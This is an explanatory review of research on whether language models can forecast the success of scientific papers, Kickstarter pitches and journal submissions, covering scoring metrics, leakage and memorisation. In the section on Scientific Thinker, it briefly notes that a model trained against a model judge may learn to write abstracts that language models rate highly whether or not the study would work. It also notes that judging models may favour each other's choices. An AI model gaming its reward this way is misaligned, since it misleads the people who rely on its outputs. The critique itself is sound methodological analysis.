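# Can language models forecast the future success of papers, products and creative works?

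## What a success forecast predicts and how it is scored

A success forecast uses an item's content to predict how well the item will do, before anyone knows the outcome. The item may be a scientific paper, a business idea, a film synopsis, a song or a household product, and success may mean citations, funding, ticket sales or plays. Journal editors, investors and studio readers make such forecasts as part of their work. Researchers now ask large language models to do the same, and compare the models' forecasts with what happened and, where possible, with forecasts from experts, crowds or markets.

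One item from these tests is a pitch for a donation app. The app lists nonprofits that its makers have vetted, lets users give in under a minute, charges a flat 1% fee and sends updates on how the money was used. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, took the pitch from Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money towards products still in development, and showed a summary without names to managers, investors and language models. A reader of that summary can ask three separate questions: how much money the campaign will raise, whether the app is well conceived, and whether its makers are right that people hold back from giving because they cannot tell which charities to trust.

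Even the question about money must specify whether success means reaching the funding goal or raising more than other campaigns. The pitch matches hply, a campaign in the study's project list that raised $6,604 towards a goal of $35,000. It fell far short of its goal but raised more than 16 of the 29 other campaigns in the study, so a forecaster who ranked it slightly above the middle would have been right.

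### Impact, quality and replication

Impact is how much people later use or notice a work, measured in citations, sales, plays or funds raised. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a paper's impact as the sum of its expected citations in each year after publication. Under this definition, the number of citations a paper actually receives is only evidence of its impact.

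Quality is how good a work is by the standards of competent judges, whatever attention it gets. Academics who try to define research quality usually settle on rigour, originality and significance, according to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025). Significance includes a work's likely future value to scholars or society, so quality and impact overlap by definition, but they still differ. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) explains that researchers also cite papers to criticise them or to give background, and that citations mostly reflect influence on other scientists. A citation count may therefore undervalue a paper whose strength is its rigour or its use to society.

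Replication means testing a published finding again with new data, and it succeeds if the effect reappears by a stated criterion. It is the closest measurable proxy for whether the finding is true. The success rate depends heavily on the criterion. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeated studies from 164 papers and judged the results in thirteen ways, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

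Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, looked at 80 papers from three replication projects and found that papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that succeeded. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, used 190 replication attempts from eight collections and found that citation counts did not predict replication success. The larger sample is not clearly better, since it includes collections that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy left out because the replicators had chosen which findings to test. Neither result supports treating a citation count as evidence that a finding is true. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated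 that their citations fell by an average of 14% afterwards.

### Why success is hard to forecast

Outcomes are very unequal. The 30 Kickstarter campaigns raised between $10 and $481,926, and three of them raised 79% of the total. The mean was about $44,000, but the median was about $2,600. Citations are also unequal. In psychology, nearly 40% of articles receive five or fewer citations within three years, and 1.3% receive more than 50, according to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*.

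Big successes are therefore rare, so the base rate, the share of all items in a group that succeed, is low. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) tracked links posted on Twitter in February 2015 and found that fewer than 3% of the posts were retweeted by at least ten people. A forecaster who predicted that every post would fall short of ten retweeters would have been right more than 97% of the time without ever finding a hit.

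Early luck also compounds, a process known as cumulative advantage. A song that happens to get a few extra plays on its first day rises in the chart, where more people see it and play it. The best-known demonstration is the Music Lab experiment, in which separate groups of listeners turned different songs into hits. Two items of equal merit can therefore differ widely in success, and reading them carefully beforehand would not show which would do better.

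Martin and colleagues write success as s = f(q) + ε, where q stands for everything stable about the item, which they call skill, and ε stands for luck. Even if a forecaster knew q exactly, items of equal skill would still have different outcomes. F is the variance among items of equal skill divided by the variance among all items. The best attainable R², the share of the variance in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, is then 1 − F. If luck makes up 60% of the variance, a forecaster who knows skill exactly gets an R² of 0.4. In simulated networks modelled on Twitter, a forecaster with perfect knowledge could do far better than any real model had done, but small errors in judging an item's quality sharply lowered the best attainable R².

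### Content alone, or content with context

Some forecasters have only the item itself, such as the abstract, the pitch or the lyrics. Others also know who made it, how large the budget was, or how it sold in its first week. This context makes the task much easier. In the Twitter study, features of the content alone gave a negligible R², which stayed well below 0.05 even with the past record of the same link added. Basic facts about the person posting, such as the number of followers, gave close to 0.2. Adding the number of retweets on that person's earlier posts raised R² to 0.42 on the full set of 852 million tweets and to 0.48 on the subset with complete data.

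That measure of past success alone predicted almost as well as all the features together, so Martin and colleagues infer that much of the unexplained half is luck. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Their content features were labels such as the web domain, the subject category and a topic taken from the headline. No program read the linked article closely, so the figure of 0.05 is a poor guide to how much a current language model could learn from the article.

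Forecasts that use early results are easier still. A film's opening weekend predicts its total takings well, but it comes too late for anyone deciding whether to make the film. A forecast from early sales amounts to expecting current popularity to continue, whereas a forecast from content points to something the maker could still change.

Two forecasters can be compared fairly only if both had the same information. Csaszar and colleagues therefore removed names, the money raised so far and backers' comments from every summary. Such removal is never complete. The summary of the donation app still mentions that its founders had led people operations at a technology company that later went public, and this fact about the makers might well sway a reader.

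### How a language model produces a forecast

A language model is trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. To get a forecast, a researcher gives it a prompt containing the item and a question, and the model generates an answer, which may be a choice between two items, a rating or a probability. The answer is based on patterns in the training text. The model does not simulate a market, and it can look things up only if it has a search tool. In the Kickstarter study, the prompt asked the model to analyze two pitches in about 300 words, covering matters such as market size, competition and risk, and then to name the one that would raise more money. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, 870 comparisons in all, and the number of wins determined each project's rank.

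Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of one task, which adjusts its internal numerical weights. Prompting leaves those weights unchanged. Tong and colleagues gave open models pairs of papers from the same field and period and rewarded them for picking the paper with more citations. One 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 69.7% of test pairs right with prompting alone and 82.7% after this training. The gain depended on a dataset of 720,341 pairs with known citation counts, and few fields have records of past success on that scale.

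### Scoring a ranking

Pairwise accuracy is how often a forecaster picks the more successful of two items, and random guessing scores 50%. Tong and colleagues use a stricter version in which the model sees each pair of papers in both orders and must choose correctly both times. Random guessing then scores 25%, and a model that always picks the first paper scores zero.

A rank correlation measures how well a predicted ordering agrees with the actual one, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Suppose five songs finish in the order A, B, C, D, E, and a forecaster had predicted B, A, C, E, D. The forecaster ordered eight of the ten pairs correctly and two wrongly (A with B, and D with E), so the pairwise accuracy p is 0.8. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total, which here is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.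 When there are no ties, the shares of correct and wrong pairs are p and 1 − p, so τ = 2p − 1.

Spearman's correlation is ρ = 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and S is the sum of the squared differences between each item's predicted and actual rank. In the example, four songs are one place off, so S = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The forecast C, A, B, D, E also has two pairs in the wrong order, so p and τ are unchanged. But song C is now two places off and A and B are one place off, so S rises to 6 and ρ falls to 0.7. Because the differences are squared, one large misplacement can lower ρ more than several small ones.

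Kendall's τ and Spearman's correlation are easy to confuse. The best model in the Kickstarter study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79% of pairs correctly, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.58. The study drops tied pairs, and two campaigns tied at $10 each. The Spearman correlation for the same ranking was 0.74. Pairwise accuracy and τ weight every pair equally, so misordering campaigns that raised $10 and $14 lowers the score as much as misordering campaigns that raised $10 and $481,926. Spearman's correlation accounts for how many places an item is off, but not for the difference in money raised. In an otherwise perfect ranking, swapping the campaigns that raised $14 and $25 lowers it as much as swapping those that raised $138,547 and $428,684.

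When the outcome is either success or failure, the usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success was scored above a randomly chosen failure. Suppose two startups that succeeded scored 0.9 and 0.4, and three that failed scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The success has the higher score in five of the six success-failure pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give about 0.5. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, the share of startups that succeed. With a hundred copies of each failure, the AUC would still be 0.83, but the second success would rank 102nd, and an investor who could fund only ten startups would miss it.

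### Scoring a probability

When a forecaster states a probability, the score should depend on how confident the forecast was. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives five films an 80% chance of making a profit and another five a 20% chance. Three films in the first group and one in the second make a profit. If a profit counts as 1 and no profit as 0, the squared gaps between forecast and outcome in the first group are 0.04 for each of the three successes and 0.64 for each of the two failures, or 1.40 in total. The second group adds 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80. The Brier score is the average over all ten films, 2.20/10 = 0.22.

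In 1973 Allan Murphy published a way to split this score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and the frequencies that follow. The forecaster said 80% for a group where 60% succeeded and 20% for a group where 20% did, so the calibration error is the average of 0.2² and 0², or 0.02. Resolution is how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall base rate, here 40%. Both groups differ from it by 0.2, so resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The score is calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22, as before.

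A Brier score means little without the base rate, as the split shows. Someone who gave all ten films a 40% chance would have perfect calibration, no resolution and a score of 0.24, only slightly worse than the forecaster who tried to tell them apart. If only 2% of films made a profit, someone who always said 2% would get a score that looks excellent, 0.0196, without distinguishing the profitable films from the others.

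Prediction markets produce probabilities from a crowd's bets. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a finding replicates and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 45% expects to gain 15 cents per contract and buys, while one who puts it at 20% sells. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until few traders see enough profit in moving it further, and the price then serves as the group's probability. Before the replications took place, experts bet this way on the studies that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy analysed. The final prices, between 0 and 1, represent the experts' belief that each study would replicate. They are approximate, because a price can settle some way from what the participants believe when there are few traders or the stakes are small.

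### Leakage and the defences against it

A good score does not show that a model can forecast if information about the outcome reached it through its training data or the test material, a problem called leakage. For example, if a model's training text runs to 2025, it may include reviews and box-office reports of a 2023 film, and the model's "forecast" for that film may be recall. Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date does not reliably fix this, because models are poor at judging what date their knowledge comes from, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026).

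The design of a test can also leak answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a test run in 2025 includes only questions that already have an answer, the answer must be no, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. They also warn that news coverage thins out after a company shuts down, so a test built afterwards from news reports will contain too few failures. When a model is compared with a human market, the market's old prices may be in its training data, so a model that matches the market may be copying it.

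The simplest defence is to test only on items newer than the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Stated cutoffs are approximate. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This may have been a guess, since the press had discussed such a visit in October. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or, more strictly, testing only on items newer than the model's release date.

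Anonymising the items is another defence, which works for obscure items but much less well for famous ones. A model can recognise Titanic, for example, from a synopsis about a luxury liner and an iceberg. The Kickstarter researchers checked their summaries by searching Google for likely keywords, which rarely brought up the original campaign within the first several pages of results.

In a prospective test, researchers record the forecasts before the outcomes exist, so a model cannot recall them. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard. Csaszar and colleagues combined it with both other defences. They chose campaigns launched after every model's cutoff, removed the names, and deposited the forecasts in a public archive before the results were known. The drawback is that researchers must wait for the outcomes, which takes weeks for a Kickstarter campaign but years for a paper's citations.

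## Predicting which papers will be cited

Citations are the easiest kind of success to study at scale. Databases hold citation counts for millions of papers, and most titles and abstracts are free to read, so a researcher can show a model the text of a past paper and compare the model's forecast with the actual count. *LLM4Impact* (Cao, Flicke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first citation forecasters used hand-picked features, such as the author's reputation, the rank of the journal or conference, and early citations. Language models made it practical to forecast citations from the text itself.

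### Training a judge on pairs of papers

Tong and colleagues drew their training pairs from 2.1 million papers posted through 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before a journal accepts them. They matched papers by narrow subject category and date, and kept a pair only if the citation gap was at least 8 and at least 30% of the higher count. If the more cited paper had 40 citations, for example, the other could have at most 28. Physics accounted for 83% of the pairs.

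The models were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and a program adjusts it to make the rewarded ones more likely. The model reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and ends with its pick, A or B. It does this eight times for each pair. A correct pick earns 1 and a wrong pick earns 0, and the program compares each reward with the average of the eight. If five answers are right, the program makes those five more likely and the other three less likely. If all eight are right, or all wrong, the model learns almost nothing from the pair. The reward depends only on the final letter, not on whether the reasoning is sound.

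Tong and colleagues call the trained models Scientific Judge. In one test, the 30-billion-parameter version compared two papers from July 2025, one on a method for training language models and the other on generating varied instructions as training data. It correctly picked the training method, on the grounds that optimisation algorithms tend to last while pipelines for making data change quickly.

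The table gives this model's results before and after training. All figures use the strict both-orders scoring, in which guessing gives 25%.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers through 2024, same fields as training | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers from September to December 2025 only | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
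| Online attention (Altmetric scores) | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with no special training, scored 81.6% on the main test. The trained model led by 11 pairs in 1,000, too few to say that it is better. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%) and worse in mathematics and physics. So a general model from 2026 already does about as well as a much smaller one trained on hundreds of thousands of examples. Neither Tong and colleagues nor the other teams whose citation forecasts appear below asked human researchers to judge the same pairs, so it is unknown how a specialist would score.

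### How much the pairs give away

The test pairs are easier than the choices that editors and funders face. In the main test, the more cited paper needed at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. A pair with 64 and 32 citations qualifies, while one with 60 and 40 does not. The rule also excludes comparisons between two ordinary papers, because at least one must have 32 citations. Requiring a clear gap is reasonable, since a difference of three citations is mostly luck and would make a poor label. But the 82.7% accuracy is for pairs with a clear winner, and it is weak evidence of accuracy on pairs that end up close together.

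The strict scoring, by contrast, makes the models look worse than ordinary accuracy would, because it counts a pair only if the model gets it right in both orders. Ordinary pairwise accuracy also gives half credit for pairs the model gets right in only one order. The trained model's strict score of 82.7% therefore corresponds to an ordinary accuracy between 82.7% and 91.4%, and the untrained model's 69.7% to one between 69.7% and 84.9%. These ranges overlap, so part of the 13-point gain may come from the model no longer being swayed by which paper it reads first. This order effect is clear in a very small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 5.3% before training, far below guessing, because it kept choosing by position. Its ordinary accuracy was at most 52.7%. After training, its strict score was 61.9%, which is above that maximum, so it had also learned something about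 papers.

The review-score test needs similar care. The International Conference on Learning Representations publishes its reviewers' ratings, and Tong and colleagues kept only the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions, after dropping papers whose reviewers disagreed most. The median rating gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The 88.5% result shows that a model trained on citations can tell very well-rated submissions from very poorly rated ones. The test left out the papers in between, on which reviewers spend most of their effort. The Altmetric pairs were labelled by a score that combines news coverage, social media and similar mentions, and their gaps were also large, at least 96 points.

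Accuracy falls with smaller gaps and more fields. In *SCIIMPACT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 215,928 pairs across 19 fields, from physics to art and sociology. Each citation pair matched two papers from the same field and year, both with at least 10 citations and one with at least twice as many as the other. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on all kinds of success at once. Each pair appeared in only one order, so guessing gives 50%.

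| Kind of success | OpenAI's o4-mini | Qwen3-4B before fine-tuning | Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 68.8% | 63.0% | 69.9% |
| Awards | 77.2% | 68.0% | 83.7% |
| References in patents | 60.4% | 54.9% | 64.0% |
| News and social media mentions | 62.7% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Stars on the code-sharing site GitHub | 65.8% | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| Dataset downloads | 58.9% | 56.0% | 63.0% |
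| Model downloads | 55.7% | 54.1% | 64.4% |

The fine-tuned model picked the more cited paper 69.9% of the time, against at least 82.7% for the larger Scientific Judge. Smaller citation gaps probably explain much of the difference, but Zhu and colleagues also had far fewer training pairs and included fields where citations are scarce. Patents were harder to predict than citations. They depend on whether a company takes up an idea, which an abstract seldom reveals. Some of what predicts one kind of success also seems to predict the others. A model fine-tuned on all seven kinds averaged 68.5%, while separate models fine-tuned on one kind each averaged 63.2%.

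### Ranking everything published in a season

Funders and readers usually need to find the few important papers among thousands, rather than choose between two. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) tests a forecaster on this task. It uses a language model only to turn each title and abstract into a list of 4,096 numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. A small neural network then estimates the paper's citations one to five years later from this list and the publication date. The network trains in about five minutes on one graphics processor.

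Li and Jacobson trained their model on older papers, using only the citation counts available by early 2021, and tested it on papers from that time. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with the actual ranking by five-year citations. The correlation was lower, at 0.47, for PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from highly cited papers. PageRank depends on what happens to the citing papers later, which is further removed from the content of the abstract. The model predicted five-year counts better than one-year counts, which Li and Jacobson attribute to noise in early citations.

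They then compared the network with two general language models, GPT-4o and Hermes 3, on 62,555 papers from the first months of 2024. All three used only information available before those papers appeared, except that the model that produces the number lists dates from 2025 and may have been trained on some later text. The network's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with citations two years later, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.31 for Hermes 3, which were asked to estimate the citation count directly. The 5% of papers that the network ranked highest received 36.7% of all citations, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4o's top 5% and about 5% expected for a random 5%. Both language models date from 2024, and stronger models might close much of the gap, as GPT-5.4 did on pairs.

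Some of the correlation of 0.62 probably comes from knowing which fields cite a lot. Li and Jacobson ranked all papers together without adjusting for field, so a forecaster gains by placing machine learning above pure mathematics. Tong and colleagues removed this advantage by pairing papers within a category. Even allowing for field differences, a title and abstract predict citations much better than the content labels in the Twitter study predicted retweets.

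Cao and colleagues tried to predict the citation count itself, year by year. Using 2 million papers from 2005 to 2020, they built a system that applies a language model to the abstract and combines the output with a network of the paper's authors, venue and references. The network includes only the citations each reference had when the new paper came out. They trained on papers up to 2017 and tested on 500,000 papers from 2018 to 2020. On the test papers, the average error for five-year citations was 0.87 on the logarithm of one plus the count, or a factor of about 2.4. For a paper that ends with 6 citations, the test median, a typical error would put the forecast near 2 or near 16.

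Averaged over the five yearly forecasts, the system's error was 0.786, against 0.844 for NAIP, an earlier fine-tuned model that uses only the title and abstract. Information about the authors, venue and references therefore helped, but forecasts from the text alone were nearly as accurate. Small untrained Qwen models did far worse, with errors of 1.7 to 2.1. They may have been able to rank papers to some extent but not to estimate normal citation counts, a failure that a pairwise test would not detect. Errors were largest for computer science papers and also grew most in that field between the older and newer papers, while forecasts for history papers were as good for the later years as for the earlier ones.

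### What the models pick up on

A model can predict that a paper will be highly cited because its topic is about to become popular, because it offers a tool, dataset or survey that many people will need to cite, or because it comes from widely read researchers. A funder would want to know which reason applies, because only some of them help identify research that would otherwise be overlooked.

Topic explains part of the judge's accuracy. Tong and colleagues built 245 pairs of papers with similar abstracts, measured with the same kind of embeddings that Li and Jacobson used, and training still raised accuracy. They also built 541 pairs in which both papers involved the same computer science professor and came out in the same quarter and category. Across both sets and two model sizes, the gains ranged from 8.3 to 11.8 points, close to the gains on the main test for the larger model. So the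 judge had learned more than broad topic or a professor's fame. The controls are incomplete, since two papers by one professor can have very different co-authors, and two papers on one subject can use methods of very different popularity.

Much of what the judge learned was specific to a field. When Tong and colleagues trained the larger model only on computer science pairs, its accuracy on physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% after training on all fields. Some sense of what gets cited does seem to carry over between fields. The computer science set was about a tenth the size of the full one, which may explain part of the gap. Biology was absent from the training data, and accuracy on biology preprints rose by 5.6 points, or 9 pairs out of 160.

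Li and Jacobson ranked papers published between April 2025 and April 2026 by predicted five-year citations. The top 20 consists largely of technical reports on new AI models, including Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and Kimi K2. The forecast is reasonable because thousands of researchers will use these models and cite the reports. It is of little use for finding neglected work, since researchers would notice a release from Google anyway. The network isn't given author names, but a well-known model's name in a title identifies its makers nearly as well.

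Cao and colleagues tested how names and venues affect the forecasts by changing one fact at a time in 20 computer science papers. Changing the venue moved the forecasts most, and changing the authors moved them much less. With the larger of their two models, replacing the abstract with another paper's lowered the predicted five-year count by 35 citations on average, and keeping only the abstract's first sentence lowered it by 48. Shuffling the sentences lowered it by about 1, so the model responds to the abstract's content and hardly at all to the order of its sentences.

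These tests show what the system relies on, in a sample of 20 papers from one field, but not what would happen to a real paper. A prestigious conference selects papers that its reviewers expect to matter and also brings them readers, and a forecaster trained on past papers cannot separate the two effects. The change in the forecast therefore does not measure the benefit of publishing there. Venue was also missing for more than half of the 2 million papers.

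### Forecast or memory

Some of this accuracy could come from recall, since the papers in the main tests are old enough to be in the models' training data. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model reproduces a paper's bibliographic details more accurately when the paper has more citations. The model begins to shift from inventing plausible details to recalling real ones at around 90 citations, and beyond about 1,200 it reproduces the record almost word for word. A model can therefore do well on a test that pairs a famous paper with an obscure one just by recognising the famous one.

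Models may remember the winner instead of forecasting it, and this risk is clearest for the Nobel Prize, because prize-winning papers are among the most discussed in science. Zhu and colleagues asked models which of two papers by the same scientist won the prize. Before fine-tuning, models averaged 73.7% on these pairs and 60.6% on best-paper awards. After fine-tuning, they averaged 89.8% and 74.8%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is not purely a test of forecasting, but argue that memory cannot be the main factor, since fine-tuning would then add little. That argument is weak, because fine-tuning can teach a model to make better use of what it remembers.

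In *LLM-Metrics*, Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) tested whether a model's memory of a paper could alone serve as an early measure of its impact, on the theory that papers which attract attention leave a stronger trace in training data. They gave 17 open models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024, then compared each paper's score with its citations in May 2026. The correlation was 0.15 for the models combined and 0.18 for the best single model, a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters.

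This is a very weak measure of impact, but it is reassuring as an estimate of leakage, at least for recent papers and open models of that generation. Recall of this kind could explain only a small part of the correlations of 0.58 and 0.62 that Li and Jacobson report. It could contribute more with larger models and with older, more famous papers. Questions about authors were best at separating highly cited papers from others, which fits the idea that models memorize well-known names most strongly.

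Shen and colleagues also found a higher correlation for 2024 papers (0.19) than for 2023 papers (0.06). Since the 2024 papers had hardly any citations when the models were trained, they conclude that the models had not simply memorised citation counts. With only 134 papers from 2024, the difference between the years could easily be chance. Even if it is real, it does not rule out leakage, because a model trained on early discussion of a paper has information about its reception that a forecaster working on the day of publication would not.

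The best evidence that models can forecast citations, rather than just recall them, comes from papers that appeared after a model did. Going by release dates, Tong and colleagues found that the larger judge scored 81.4% on the 194 pairs from September to December 2025, almost the same as on older papers. In Li and Jacobson's comparison, GPT-4o also reached 0.34 on papers from after its stated cutoff.

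The training labels of Scientific Judge still contain a subtler kind of leakage. Tong and colleagues gathered papers up to 7 December 2025, and their prompt gives the date as 10 December 2025, so the citation counts for 2024 papers probably include citations made during 2025. A model can learn from those counts which topics were popular in 2025 and use this to judge papers published that year. A forecaster in September 2025 could not have known what people would cite in the following months. The 2025 papers also had less than 19 months to collect citations before the count in July 2026, and in computer science and physics the more cited paper in each pair needed at least 32 by then. This favours papers that catch on quickly, and Tong and colleagues note that some important papers take years to be recognised.

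Most of LLM4Impact's evidence that it can forecast citations is weaker than it looks, because its language model may remember which papers became influential. Cao and colleagues call their 2018 to 2020 papers "fresh", and they were new to the parts of the system trained on earlier papers. But the larger version is built on Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, whose training data could include both the papers and several years of responses to them. Cao and colleagues rule out memory because small untrained models estimated citation counts poorly, but a model can recognise an influential paper without knowing its count. Removing the language model raised the system's error by about 13%, and some of the language model's contribution may come from memory.

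Comparing scores before and after a model's training cutoff can mislead, because the papers in the two periods may differ in other ways. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measured how closely ideas from language models match what people went on to publish, splitting papers from January to August 2026 at one Google model's March cutoff. Leakage should have made the matches better before the cutoff, but on the citation-based measure they were better after it in all sixteen comparisons. Human papers scored against one another shifted the same way, so the papers themselves had changed. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) ran a similar check on GPT-4.1 and found hit rates of 0.744 and 0.728 for the two periods. It still does not call its test free of contamination, because the periods also differed in their numbers of papers and possibly in the difficulty of their topics,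 and because a stated cutoff does not show exactly what a model was trained on.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) changes the question so that memory should help less. It measures success by results on a shared benchmark, and the model must say which of two ideas did better. The paper argues that memorisation is implausible because a model would have to memorise outcomes for pairs of ideas across 1,918 leaderboards. A model may need to remember much less than that, since knowing that one method became the standard would be enough to judge many pairs. The stronger evidence is a test on entries from 2024 onwards with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1, whose cutoff is December 2023. The fine-tuned models matched or beat GPT-5, even though GPT-5 had a later cutoff and so was more likely to have seen the answers.

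### Using a judge to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues then used Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to read the title and abstract of a recent paper and write the title and abstract of a follow-up study. The proposed studies had no citations to count, so the reward came from the judge. For each starting paper, the model wrote eight proposals, and the 4-billion-parameter judge compared every pair, 28 in all. Each proposal's reward was the fraction of its seven comparisons that it won, and training made the model more likely to write proposals like the winners. The starting papers were 4,000 highly cited ones from January to July 2025.

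Tong and colleagues had the trained and untrained versions each generate an idea for the same paper, then asked three other models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which idea would be cited more. The majority vote favored the trained 30-billion-parameter version 81.5% of the time. Against ideas from the three judging models, the trained version won 54.2% of the time on average, up from 30.3% before training. It won more often than not against GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, but only 43.0% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro.

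No person judged these ideas, and no one carried them out. Tong and colleagues defend the method by showing that the three-model vote picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, but those papers reported completed work. A proposal has only its abstract, and a model trained to win comparisons may learn to write abstracts that language models rate highly whether or not the study would work. In one of their controls, the teacher was an ordinary model that had not been trained on citations, and the resulting proposals still beat the original model's 73.0% of the time. This suggests that most of the improvement came from training the model to write what another language model rates highly. Learning from citations added 8.5 points.

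Li and Jacobson compared three ways of producing a proposal, and the result depended heavily on which model judged them. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 combined an influential older paper with a promising recent one into 32 proposals, and their citation forecaster chose the best. In the second, Claude Haiku made the choice instead. The third produced a single proposal with no selection. GPT-5.4 compared the results in 300 trials. It rated the forecaster's choices above unselected proposals by 48% to 36%, with the rest tied, but rated Claude's choices above the forecaster's by 62% to 22%. When the forecaster judged the same proposals, it rated its own choices above Claude's 96% of the time.

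The forecaster's near-unanimous vote is weak evidence, because it had picked those proposals for their high scores. GPT-5.4's preference is also open to doubt, since language models have similar tastes and may favor each other's choices. GPT-5.4 rated the forecaster's picks higher than the unselected proposals on significance and clarity, but not on novelty or technical soundness. This is roughly what one would expect from a forecaster trained on citations, which depend heavily on how many people care about a topic. Li and Jacobson suggest following the proposals over time to see whether the chosen ones earn citations, but someone would first have to do the research.

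## Predicting which journal tier an idea will reach

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained a forecaster on journals' decisions to accept or reject papers, which come long before anyone can count citations. They object to citations, the signal behind Scientific Judge, because citations take years to build up, depend on the authors' networks and the journal's prestige, and do not yet exist when a reviewer has to judge an idea. The objection about prestige applies even more strongly to their own signal, because a journal's prestige has some influence on a paper's citations but entirely determines its tier in their study.

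### From article to labelled pitch

Gong and colleagues covered eight social science fields. For the test, they had a language model, Qwen3-235B, reduce each of a set of articles published after 30 June 2025 to a pitch of 120 to 150 words. Each pitch sets out the problem, the gap in earlier work, the research question and the claimed contribution, but omits the results, the authors and the journal. One pitch describes a study of whether employers rate job applicants differently when a résumé lists video gaming instead of volleyball.

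The researchers labelled each pitch exceptional, strong, fair or limited, based on the journal that had published the article. In management, experts on the research team sorted 19 journals into tiers, with the Academy of Management Journal at the top and the Journal of Managerial Psychology at the bottom. In the other seven fields, experts nominated journals for each tier, and the team checked the nominations against published rankings and citation metrics. Citations therefore still affect the labels indirectly, and journal reputations probably depend partly on citation rates anyway, as *In which fields do higher impact journals publish higher quality articles?* (2022) points out.

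For each field, the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano and two open Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 2,094 to 5,593 other labeled pitches. Each model reads a pitch and answers with one word, the tier, without writing out any reasoning. Training raises the probability the model gives the correct word. The 24 models together required about $80 in fees and 72 hours of graphics-processor time.

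The test had 200 pitches per field, or 120 in management, split equally between the tiers, so guessing gives 25%.

| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
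| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

Choosing the best of several models by their scores on the test pitches inflates these figures slightly, but all 24 fine-tuned models outperformed the same models before fine-tuning, by 35 points on average. Leakage is a minor concern, because the newest frontier models were the most likely to have had the test articles in their training data, and they still scored close to chance.

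### Why frontier models scored so low

In management, 11 frontier models from early 2026 averaged 31.1%. Most concentrated their answers in one or two tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 87% of the pitches the same label, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest tier. The prompt partly explains this. It described exceptional work as having "field-reshaping potential" and limited work as lacking both novelty and usefulness, and few articles in established journals fit either description. It also did not indicate that the four tiers were equally common.

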